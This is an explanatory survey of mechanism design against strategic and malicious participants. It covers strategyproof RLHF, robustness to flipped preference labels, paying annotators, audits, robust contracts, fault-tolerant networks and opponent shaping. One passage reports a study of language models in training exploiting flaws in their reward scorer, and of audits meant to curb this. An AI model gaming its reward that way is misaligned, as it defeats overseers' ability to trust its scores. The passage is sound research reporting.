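Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labellers see pairs of answers and pick the better one. A statistical model fitted to these choices assigns each answer a score, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. If labellers disagree about what the chatbot should be like, each has a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

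*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labellers who each value an answer by a weighted sum of its features. The aim is to maximise welfare, the labellers' average utility. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Existing methods fail this test even with two labellers and two possible answers. Suppose the first labeller cares only about detail and the second only about warmth:

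| | Detail | Warmth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 |

If both labellers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the chatbot gives A. But suppose the first labeller chooses as if they disliked warmth as much as they like detail. The two labellers' weights on warmth then cancel out, only detail counts, and the chatbot gives B. The first labeller's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

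Labellers can exaggerate because the usual statistical model treats consistency as strength of feeling. It assumes that someone who values two answers at r₁ and r₂ picks the first with probability

exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A person picks the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 99% of the time when it is 5. Someone who always picks answers with bullet points therefore seems to care enormously about bullet points.

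This lets a single labeller do great damage. Suppose nine labellers value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the tenth has the opposite preference. B has bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the tenth labeller picks answers with bullet points so consistently that he seems to value them at 20, B's total exceeds A's and the system chooses B, which lowers average utility from 0.9 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic labeller can reduce welfare almost to zero under a recent method designed for labellers who disagree.

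If all labellers already answer with complete consistency, they cannot exaggerate, because they can change which answer they pick but not how strongly they seem to prefer it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that as labellers approach complete consistency, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue by a separate vote.

### Why strategyproof methods can do badly

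Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

The proof treats RLHF as an election in which the possible answers are the candidates. It then uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. In the form of the theorem used here, a strategyproof voting rule must either always choose one particular voter's favourite or always choose between the same two candidates.

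Both rules can produce very poor answers. Suppose the chatbot always gives the answer that the first of ten labellers likes best. That labeller values X at 1 and Y at 0.99, while the other nine value X at 0 and Y at 1. The chatbot gives X, for an average utility of 0.1, although Y would give 0.999. If the chatbot instead chooses between two fixed answers, every labeller may dislike both.

Kleine Buening and colleagues escape this result by assuming that the chatbot can adjust every feature independently. Their method then takes three steps:

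1. From each labeller's choices, estimate the weight that the labeller gives to each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights.
3. Choose the behaviour that scores best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

If the features are independent and the estimates are exact, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The chatbot's answers become as warm as possible if the median labeller wants warmth, and as cold as possible if not. A labeller who wants warmth gains nothing by misreporting, since exaggerating doesn't move the median and voting against warmth could only make the answers colder. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because it requires that voters be able to rank the candidates in any order, and here the available answers and the labellers' weights restrict the possible rankings.

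Because the estimates are in fact uncertain, a labeller may still gain a little by lying. With n comparisons per labeller and d features, the gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The limit also depends on how well the comparisons cover everything the chatbot might do, because a lie could push the chatbot towards behaviour far from the best. If labellers are honest, the loss of welfare is at most roughly proportional to

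√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

More labellers reduce √(d/k) but raise k√(d/n), so doubling their number requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep k√(d/n) the same.

The independence assumption is demanding because real answers often involve trade-offs, as in the example where the only way to get more detail was to give up warmth. The median also ignores strength of feeling. If six of ten labellers slightly like jokes and four can't stand them, the six win, although leaving jokes out would produce more welfare. The welfare bound relies on the median weight approaching the average as more labellers join, which need not happen if a minority feels much more strongly than the majority.

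The median gives labellers a reason to be honest, and it also limits the influence of a malicious one. That labeller has one vote on each feature, which matters only when the other votes are almost evenly divided. Unlike the fines, this limit doesn't depend on the labeller caring about money.

### Tolerating corrupted feedback

Other researchers make no assumption about why labels are wrong and just limit how many are. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider K comparisons and an adversary who sees each true label and may flip up to C of them. The learner knows C, or at least an upper limit on it. When the aim is the best average result, and ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the learner's regret is at most

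√K + C

With 10,000 comparisons, √K is 100, so 100 flipped labels double the bound. If the adversary always flips 5% of the labels, C is K/20 and the bound on loss per comparison does not shrink to zero as K grows.

The method gives less weight to comparisons of unfamiliar kinds, where a false label would mislead the learner most. It sets each weight before it receives the label, so the adversary can't influence the weight by flipping that label. In experiments with four kinds of attack, it consistently had lower regret than a similar robust method without the weights.

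False labels do more harm if the learner cares mainly about rare bad outcomes. When the goal is to improve the worst tenth of outcomes, the C term in the bound grows tenfold, while the √K term grows only about threefold. An adversary can concentrate its label flips on the cases that make up that tenth.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends such guarantees to several agents that learn to act together from previously collected data. An attacker may alter a fraction ε of the data in any way. The error is roughly proportional to ε if the data cover all kinds of behaviour well, but proportional to √ε if coverage is weaker. When 1% of the data are corrupted, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1.

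How much an attacker can do with a few labels depends on the attack. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add new comparisons may need a great many, and other work in which flipping a small, well-chosen set is enough. It proposes a defence against up to a fixed number of flips for direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on the comparisons without first estimating how good each answer is.

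These methods handle honest mistakes and sabotage equally well, because only the number of false labels matters. They offer no protection if every labeller misreports slightly, since the corrupted share may then be close to 100%. The median method is designed for that case. A company that hires thousands of strangers with no stake in the chatbot's opinions should probably worry more about a corrupted minority. If it instead asks political groups to shape those opinions, it should expect all of them to exaggerate.

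### Labellers who save effort

Most labellers probably don't want to steer the model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that they mean no harm but will answer carelessly if nobody checks. Checking is hard because people can legitimately prefer different answers, so there is often no true label to compare with. One solution is for the company to mix in "golden questions", whose answers it already knows, and base pay on how labellers answer them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses how to design such payments when the company can't see how hard anyone works.

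Pay for accuracy becomes expensive when labellers have an AI assistant that is usually right. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model an assistant that errs with probability p and a labeller who can accept its suggestion or check it. Suppose that effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a mistake with probability e and costs e²/2. If the labeller earns R for each correct label, effort raises expected pay by R·p·e, so the best choice is

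e = R·p

To get labellers to catch half of the assistant's mistakes, the company must pay 5 per correct label if the assistant errs 10% of the time, and 500 if it errs 0.1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed for any given level of effort grows without limit as the assistant's error rate approaches zero.

Their solution is for the company to plant a wrong suggestion with probability ρ and pay a bonus b to labellers who correct it. A labeller's best effort is then ρ·b, which doesn't depend on p. With 5% planted mistakes and a bonus of 10, labellers again catch half of the mistakes, and the expected bonus is only 0.25 per task however good the assistant is.

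This works only if labellers can't tell planted mistakes from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the assistant has made before. It also works only if labellers want the money. Someone who wants the assistant to be wrong about one subject can correct planted mistakes on every other subject, collect most of the bonuses and still mislabel the answers that matter to them.

### Audits with penalties

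Lenders can check documents as well as change their scoring rules. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) add audits to the model in which applicants can either improve or game the score. For each feature that applicants can fake, the lender chooses the probability p of detecting a fake. It also chooses the penalty, which determines Δ, the difference in utility between being approved and being caught.

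In their main example, approval is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2. An applicant who falls short can earn a credential, inflate their income or invent assets. The expected cost of each route is:

| Route to approval | No audits | 5% detection | 40% detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

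The applicant invents assets when detection is at 5% and earns the credential when it is at 40%. In general, a fake doesn't pay if

p × Δ ≥ what the applicant saves by faking

Inventing assets saves the applicant 0.4, so a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The lender can then keep using assets to predict repayment, even though they are easy to fake. But if honest improvement costs more than approval is worth, audits only make the applicant give up.

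People also differ in how much they lose when caught. At 20% detection, the audit deters only those with Δ of at least 2. Someone who would lose only the approval has a Δ of 1 and keeps faking until detection reaches 40%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that if the lender uses one detection rate for everyone, the best rate usually leaves some people faking, because deterring those with the least to lose costs more than it is worth.

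If the law caps the penalty for lying, claims that are worth more need more checking. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) studies a rule under which anyone who reports a level below a set minimum receives that minimum without a check, and higher claims are audited with increasing probability. Suppose the minimum grade is 0.5 and anyone caught lying gets −0.5. Auditing 23% of claims to a grade of 0.8 is then enough to ensure that nobody gains by falsely claiming it, and claims to a grade of 1 need a 33% audit rate. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also sets a separate audit probability for each possible report. Despite the title, its agents are self-interested, since they lie only when they expect to gain.

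In theory, a lender could save money by making audits very rare and penalties very harsh, since only p × Δ affects the decision to fake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti object that audits sometimes accuse honest people, who then suffer the penalty. They show that a firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and little detection, whereas a planner who counts it prefers mild penalties and more detection.

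Rare penalties may also fail to change behaviour. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tests audits on language models in training, which can exploit flaws in the system that scores their answers. For the same expected fine, frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Auditing 2% of answers with a fine of 50 raised the model's win rate only from 66.6% to 67.2%, whereas auditing 20% of answers raised it to 71.4%. This is probably because a model in training learns from penalties it has received, while the applicants in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model know the risk in advance. People who have never met anyone caught by an audit may respond more like the language model than like those applicants.

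Frequent audits have another advantage if an applicant is malicious. Detecting 20% of fakes with a Δ of 2 deters self-interested applicants from inventing assets just as well as detecting 2% with a Δ of 20. A saboteur who doesn't mind the penalty will try either way, but the lender catches one attempt in five under frequent audits and only one in fifty under rare ones.

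## Unknown motives and malicious minorities

An audit deters a dishonest applicant only if the lender knows roughly which lies are possible and what the applicant would lose if caught. Designers often know less about self-interested agents, and they may also face a few people who don't respond to penalties. Economists have mainly studied the designer's lack of knowledge, while computer scientists have studied systems that mix selfish and malicious participants.

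### Rules that don't depend on beliefs

Mechanism designers traditionally assume that they and the participants agree on all the relevant probabilities. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) describes an auction that shows how far a seller could exploit that assumption. Two buyers each value an item at somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Half the time their values are independent and half the time they are identical, but each buyer knows only their own value. The seller asks for bids, sells to the higher bidder for the amount they bid, and makes both buyers accept a side bet in which each wins 1 from the seller if the bids match and pays the seller 1 if they differ.

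Honest buyers break even on the bet, on average. A buyer who bids less than their true value never matches an honest rival, so they always lose 1, which is more than they could save on the price. Both buyers therefore bid honestly, and the seller earns 0.58 on average, the item's full value to the buyer who values it more.

The scheme fails if the buyers' beliefs differ slightly from the seller's. A buyer who puts the chance of identical values at 40% expects to lose 0.2 on the bet and won't take part. An ordinary second-price auction would earn the seller only 0.42, but honest bidding is the best strategy in it whatever the buyers believe about each other.

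Economists call the view that realistic mechanisms shouldn't depend on such details the Wilson doctrine, after Robert Wilson. In 1987 Wilson warned against relying too heavily on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Carroll points out that this warning is a different claim from the doctrine, and reports that Wilson agrees with the doctrine in spirit but is surprised to get the credit. A robust rule doesn't have to be simple. For example, software licences are long because lawyers try to cover every contingency.

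Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, made the problem precise. They compared two standards for a mechanism:

- Under the first, honesty is each person's best strategy given their beliefs about the others, and this must hold for every set of beliefs that people might have.
- Under the second, called ex post incentive compatibility, nobody would regret an honest report after learning everyone else's private information, provided the others were honest too.

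The second-price auction meets the ex post standard, but the side bet doesn't, because a buyer who knew that the other buyer's value was different would refuse the bet.

Bergemann and Morris prove that letting the rules respond to people's beliefs, as the first standard allows, does not help a designer who wants one particular outcome for each combination of private information. It also does not help if people add any money they receive to the value of the outcome and the designer can set payments freely. But if the payments must add up to zero, the designer can sometimes reach goals that no ex post mechanism can.

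### A guarantee from sharing the output

A designer may also not know what the agents can do. A firm that hires a contractor may know one way to do the job but not every shortcut. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asks which contract gives such a firm the highest guaranteed profit. The uncertainty set contains every list of methods that includes the known one, so it describes doubt about the contractor's options, whereas an incentive uncertainty set describes doubt about motives. The firm sees only the output and can't make the contractor pay it.

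Suppose the known method produces output worth y on average and costs the contractor c. The firm offers a share s of the output. It can then reason as follows:

1. The known method would give the contractor sy − c, so they will use another method only if it gives them at least as much.
2. No method has a negative cost, so the contractor's pay must be at least sy − c.
3. The firm keeps (1 − s)/s for every 1 it pays out, so its expected profit is at least

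(1 − s)/s × (sy − c) = (1 − s)(y − c/s)

This guarantee is highest when s = √(c/y), where it equals (√y − √c)². If y is 100 and c is 25, the best share is one half and the guarantee is 25:

| Contractor's share | Contractor's gain from the known method | Firm's profit if they use it | Firm's guaranteed profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 75% | 50 | 25 | 17 |

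With a share of 25%, the contractor gains nothing from the known method and would switch to any effortless method that produced even a little. With a share of one half, the worst case is that the contractor finds an effortless way to produce just over 50. The contractor then gains slightly more than from the known method, and the firm gets 25 instead of 50. If no such shortcut exists, the caution is expensive, because the firm could have kept nearly 75.

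If the firm knows several methods, it should base the contract on the one with the largest √y − √c, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. A method that produces 64 at a cost of 4 creates a surplus of 60, compared with 75 for the original, but a contract based on it guarantees the firm 36, with a share of one quarter.

Carroll proves that no other way of paying for output gives a better guarantee than the best fixed share. Suppose output can be 0, 100 or 200, and the known method produces these with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A bonus for reaching 100 guarantees the firm at most 13, even at the best amount, about 58. The bonus pays no more for 200 than for 100, so the contractor could do as well with an effortless shortcut that reaches 100 less than a third of the time and never reaches 200. The firm knows only the least that the contractor will accept, but a fixed share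 keeps their incomes in proportion, so that amount also sets a minimum for the firm.

When a firm knows every method's cost and average output but not how the output varies, fixed shares also give it the best worst-case result of any contract it could choose, according to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026). *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that the worst-case shortfall from what a fully informed firm could earn grows in proportion to the number of methods. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) points out that no contract can guarantee a profit if the firm knows nothing about what the contractor can do.

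A firm that hires a series of contractors might learn about shortcuts by watching what they do. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) studies a firm that can see which method each contractor chose. If the firm can't learn anything from one contractor's choice about what the next can do, it should offer Carroll's contract every time. Otherwise, it can update its list of possible methods, so it can also use contracts to collect information.

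### What malice does to the guarantee

The guarantee depends on the contractor refusing any method that pays less than the known one. A malicious contractor would give up the 25 and produce nothing, so the firm would get nothing. The firm wouldn't lose money on wages, though, because it pays the contractor only a share of what the contractor produces.

Between these cases is a contractor who benefits privately from doing the job badly, for example by using the firm's equipment for a side business. Carroll allows for this by letting a method have a negative cost. If the private benefit is at most B, the guarantee becomes

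(√y − √(c + B))²

In the example, a private benefit of up to 11 raises the best share to 60% and reduces the guarantee to 16. If the benefit could be 75 or more, no contract guarantees any profit, so Carroll warns against using the model where an agent might steal all the output. We can think of a saboteur as an agent with a very large private benefit from doing harm. Paying a larger share can outweigh only a mild grudge.

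If the contractor had money, the firm could do better by selling the whole job for 75 and letting the contractor keep all the output. This would even protect the firm against a saboteur, who would be destroying their own property. But many agents can't pay in advance, and some principals, such as a hospital that needs working software, care about more than money.

### Objections to worst-case contracts

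One objection is that real firms rarely plan for the worst case. Carroll replies that firms also rarely assign probabilities to everything and maximise expected utility. He treats both as simplified models that can help us understand a reality somewhere in between. This is a good defence of the research, but a firm that wants to use the contract still has to decide how much profit to give up for the guarantee.

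Guarantees can also be fragile. In an example from *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024), a seller knows only the median amount that buyers would pay. If that amount is 10, the best guarantee comes from charging 10, because at least half of buyers will pay it, for an average revenue of at least 5 per buyer. But if the median is really 9.99, nobody may buy, so the best price guarantees the seller nothing just outside the uncertainty set it was designed for.

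Ball and Kattwinkel find this weakness in many well-known worst-case designs, but Carroll's fixed shares don't have it. In the example, if the known method costs 25.01 instead of 25, the guarantee from a half share falls by only 0.01. Ball and Kattwinkel contrast this with a variant in which the contractor can try several methods and submit the best result. In that variant, a contract that pays nothing below some threshold can guarantee the firm the whole surplus of 75. But if the known method is the only one and costs slightly more than expected, the contractor won't start work and the firm gets nothing.

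Their remedy is to enlarge the uncertainty set to include every distribution close to those already in it. Designs based on a single probability estimate can be just as fragile. Carroll describes a seller who thinks buyers are equally likely to value an item at 1, 2 or 3, and so charges 2. If the middle group's value is really 1.99, the seller loses half the revenue. Giving buyers back a small part of the profit prevents such sudden losses.

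Ball and Kattwinkel also show how easily a design can qualify as optimal in the worst case. A theorist can start with a design that is best under one probability estimate, then choose an uncertainty set containing only that estimate and distributions under which the design does at least as well as under the estimate. The design is then optimal in the worst case, so a claim of robustness is only as convincing as the reasons for choosing that uncertainty set.

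Several designs may also share the best guarantee. If the known method always produces exactly 100, a bonus of 50 for reaching 100 guarantees the firm 25, the same as a half share. If the contractor also has a method that produces 80 at a cost of 10, they use it under the half share and the firm gets 40, but under the bonus they stick to the original method and the firm gets 50. *Robust Procurement* (2025) proposes using the designer's best guess to choose among designs with the best guarantee. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) instead breaks ties by how designs perform when conditions differ slightly from the worst case. Both approaches avoid designs that the plain worst-case rule allows even though some alternative is never worse and sometimes better.

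The choice of what to protect also matters. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) distinguishes between maximizing the lowest payoff, maximizing the lowest share of what an informed designer would earn, and minimizing the largest regret. In the pricing problem of *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024), a seller who maximizes the lowest share also achieves 93% of the best possible performance on regret, but the seller's worst-case revenue can be as low as 68% of the best possible. Savage's dispute over payoffs and regret therefore still applies when everyone is self-interested.

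### Selfish, malicious and obedient participants

Computer scientists traditionally divide the machines in a network into correct and faulty, and design systems that work as long as the faulty share is small. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) argue that this approach fails when the machines belong to different people, because any owner might cheat to save money. If every machine whose owner cheats counts as faulty, the faulty share could be 100%. But a system designed only for selfish owners may fail when a single machine breaks down.

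Their BAR model therefore has three kinds of participant:

- Byzantine participants may do anything, as in the last section, and include people whose goals the designer doesn't know.
- Altruistic participants follow the rules even when breaking them would pay.
- Rational participants break the rules if and only if doing so raises their utility, which the designer knows.

Aiyer and colleagues used the model to build a service in which people back up their files on each other's computers. It doesn't need any altruists. With 30 co-workers, it works even if up to nine are Byzantine and all the rest are selfish.

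Suppose that having a backup is worth 5 a month to each co-worker and storing other people's files costs 1. If nobody checked, selfish members would delete those files, and soon nobody would have a backup. The service therefore makes members sign a promise to store each file. If a member later sends back the wrong data, the signed promise and the signed reply prove the misconduct. A selfish member won't risk a backup worth 5 to save 1. A Byzantine member might delete files anyway, so the service also spreads each backup over several machines. The prototype could back up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes and recover the data even if three of them failed.

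Silence is harder to punish, because a member who claims that another failed to reply may be lying. Members therefore stop serving anyone who doesn't send them an expected message, and give extra work to anyone who replies late. The designers also made sure that an evasive message never takes fewer resources to send than a helpful one.

A system can similarly combine Dorner and colleagues' fines with a median, using the fines for selfish firms and the median for malicious ones.

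### Equilibria that withstand both

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed computing meets game theory*, combined the two concerns in one definition. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can all gain by deviating together. It is t-immune if up to t players can do anything without making the others worse off. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium has both properties, and no group of k can gain by deviating even with the help of t others. A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust, since it only rules out gains by one player acting alone.

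Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, illustrate the definition with two games. In one, everyone chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In every other case, nobody gets anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets nothing, but it is not 2-resilient, because two players who switch together double their payoff.

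In the other game, a group is bargaining. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. Everyone gets the highest possible payoff when all stay, so no group of any size can gain by leaving. But if even one person leaves for no good reason, everyone who stays gets nothing, so the equilibrium isn't even 1-immune.

The 2006 paper proves that robust equilibria exist for some useful tasks. One is secret sharing, in which several people each hold a piece of a secret and must combine their pieces to recover it. The proof assumes that the players prefer learning the secret to not learning it.

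The definition is too strict for many other tasks. Suppose ten computers run a system that works even if one of them fails, and sending a message slightly lowers the sender's payoff. Computer A sends the first message, to computer B. If B is malicious and never communicates, A would do better not to contact it, because the system works anyway and A avoids the loss. But (1,1)-robustness requires A's strategy to be the best one whatever a single malicious player does. The system therefore isn't (1,1)-robust, and adding more computers doesn't help.

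BAR systems avoid this problem by assuming that rational participants are cautious. A doesn't know which machines are malicious, and it expects them to do whatever would hurt it most. It sends the message because losing its backup would be much worse than having to send it. The designer relies on the agents themselves to assume the worst. Abraham and colleagues warn in the 2011 review that a cautious strategy may be far from the best response if the malicious players do something other than the worst. Selfish participants who realise this may stop following the rules.

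Another solution is to accept a small incentive to cheat. The review describes a live video system in which no rational user can gain more than 10% by deviating. A gain that small may not be worth the trouble of writing or installing new software. Users can also join and leave freely, which earlier BAR systems didn't allow. Some of those earlier systems made computers send garbage data so that everyone used the same bandwidth.

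The designer can also plan for the kinds of odd behaviour that are likely. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared no files, as self-interest predicts, but the top 1% of sharing machines provided nearly half of all responses. Some of the people running those machines may have shared because they enjoyed it. A designer who protected the system against every conceivable behaviour would ignore the benefit of having such users.

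### The price of malice

Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, measured how much harm malicious players do to selfish ones. In their game, each computer in a grid can install anti-virus software at a cost of 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach through unprotected neighbours. An infected owner loses L. If n computers are in the grid and an unprotected one belongs to a connected group of k, its expected loss is

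L × k/n

A selfish owner therefore installs the software when the group would be larger than n/L.

For example, suppose 110 computers are arranged in ten columns of 11, L is 10, and every second column is protected. Each unprotected computer is in a group of 11, so its expected loss is 10 × 11/110 = 1, the same as the cost of the software. Nobody gains by switching, and the total cost is 110.

Malicious owners now say that they have installed the software when they haven't. One such liar in a protected column joins the unprotected columns on either side into a group of 23. The selfish owners don't know this and don't react. With each liar in a different protected column, the total cost to the selfish owners is:

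| Liars | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 110 |
| 1 | 133 |
| 2 | 180 |
| 3 | 251 |
| 4 | 346 |

The price of malice is the total cost in the worst equilibrium with malicious players, divided by the total cost in the worst equilibrium without them. In this game, when there are few liars, the extra cost grows roughly with the square of their number. Each liar connects more computers into a group, and every computer in a larger group is also more likely to be infected.

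The result changes if the selfish owners know how many liars there are, but not where, and plan for the worst. With one liar, an owner in an unprotected column of 11 fears being in a group of 23 and wants the software. The owners can reach an equilibrium in which the middle computer of each of these columns is also protected, leaving groups of five. A liar can then join at most two groups, forming a group of at most 11, so nobody has reason to change. Even with the liar in the worst place, the total cost is about 87, less than the 110 for selfish owners with no liar.

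Fear helps here because selfish owners normally buy too little protection. They ignore the infections they would pass on to others, and overestimating their own risk partly makes up for this. Moscibroda and colleagues call the improvement the fear factor, and prove that it can't exceed 48/√π, or about 27. The limit is closer to 2 when there are few liars, because selfish owners without fear never pay more than 1 each, the price of the software, and the paper's lower bound for fearful owners is 1/2 each.

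A designer could also correct selfishness directly, for example by subsidising the software. Subsidies wouldn't stop the liars, because they want to cause damage even if they lose by it. The designer can only keep them out or limit what they can do. Malicious players may also prevent the others from ever settling on a choice, by repeatedly announcing that they have installed the software and then removed it. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that one such player can't do this if every computer is connected to every other, but that two can on any network.

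## Playing against or shaping agents that learn

In most of the cases so far, a lender, seller or network designer sets the rules and other agents respond. When two learning agents interact repeatedly, as the pricing programs of two airlines might, neither sets the rules. Each learns from the other's behaviour, so each can influence what the other learns. A learner that assumes the worst can't use this influence, because it expects the other agent to do the same harm whatever the learner does.

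### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The learner's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Learner defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. Two self-interested agents who meet once therefore both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. A maximin learner also defects, in every round if the game is repeated, because defecting guarantees it at least 1 per round.

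Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other agent did in the previous one. Suppose the other agent counts each round d times as much as the one before, and there is no known last round. Its total payoff against tit-for-tat is then:

- 3/(1 − d) if it always cooperates
- 5/(1 − d²) if it alternates, starting with defection
- 5 + d/(1 − d) if it always defects

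Cooperating is best when d is at least 2/3, alternating is best between 1/4 and 2/3, and always defecting is best below 1/4. When d is 0.9, cooperating earns a total of 30, alternating earns 26.3, and always defecting earns 14. Patience, which helped buyers hold out against a learning seller, makes cooperation possible here.

Over any number of rounds, tit-for-tat scores at most 1 point less in total than constant defection guarantees. It scores 0 only when it cooperates and the other agent defects, and it then defects until that agent cooperates again, earning 5 in that round. A maximin learner that meets a patient agent gives up 2 points per round to avoid risking that 1 point.

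### Telling the learner whom it faces

Michael Littman brought the worst-case assumption into reinforcement learning, in which a learner improves by trial and error, with a 1994 method called minimax-Q. The learner keeps a table Q(s, a, o) of the long-run payoff it expects in situation s if it does a and the other agent does o. It values each situation at

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

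where π is a randomised choice of action. After each move, the learner adjusts the table entry towards the payoff it received plus the discounted value of the next situation. The result is maximin play learned from experience.

In 2001 Littman added a second option, called friend-or-foe Q-learning. The designer declares each other agent a foe or a friend. The learner treats a foe as minimax-Q does, but assumes that a friend will choose whatever is best for the learner:

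V(s) = max over a and o of Q(s, a, o)

*Searching with Opponent-Awareness* (2021) counts both methods among the notable ways of taking other agents into account. They work well if the declaration is true, but a false one can be expensive. In a game called the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if not, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The learner's payoff is:

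| Declaration | Learner's choice | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Foe | Hare | 3 | 1 |

More experience doesn't correct the mistake. A learner that wrongly expects a friend gets 0 each time it hunts stag alone, but this only confirms the value of hunting stag alone. The entry for hunting stag together stays at 4, so the learner keeps hunting stag. A learner that wrongly expects a foe hunts hare, which teaches a partner willing to hunt stag to hunt hare too, and both get 1.

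In the prisoner's dilemma, both declarations lead to defection. The foe-learner defects because that guarantees a payoff of at least 1. The friend-learner defects because the highest payoff in its table is 5, which it gets by defecting while its friend cooperates. Neither model includes an agent that cooperates only if the learner does.

### Changing what the other agent learns

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, known as LOLA, that treats the other agent as a self-interested learner and tries to influence its learning. Researchers now call this opponent shaping. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. A naive learner treats θ₂ as fixed and moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂) fastest. A LOLA learner instead tries to raise

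V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the naive step that the other agent is about to take, η is the size of that step, and ∇₂ is the slope with respect to θ₂. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the learner can change its own strategy to redirect the other agent's step. This adds a term to its slope:

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The added term multiplies how much the learner gains when the other agent changes by how much the learner can affect that change.

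We can work this out for a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 repays each cooperative move with probability r in the next round, and otherwise defects. Suppose q and r are both one half. Then:

- Raising r costs agent 1 0.75 per unit, because it cooperates more often.
- Raising q gains agent 1 3 per unit.
- Raising r increases agent 2's incentive to raise q by 3 per unit.

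A naive agent 1 accounts only for the payoff it loses by raising r, so it lowers r. Once r falls below 1/3, agent 2 does better by cooperating less, and both agents move towards defection. For a LOLA learner, the slope is −0.75 + 9η, so it raises r whenever η is above 1/12. It learns to repay cooperation because this teaches agent 2 to cooperate.

In 50 training runs on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners usually ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat. An agent gained by switching from naive learning to LOLA, but gained nothing more by looking a further step ahead. LOLA requires the other agent's strategy and payoffs, or estimates of them. It also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet.

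### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a short formula. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the learner's advantage in round t with

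A₁(t) + βγ × [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] × A₂(t)

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. The sum in brackets is positive if the learner has recently done better than expected. In that case the formula favours actions that benefit the other agent. If the learner has recently done badly, it favours actions that hurt the other agent.

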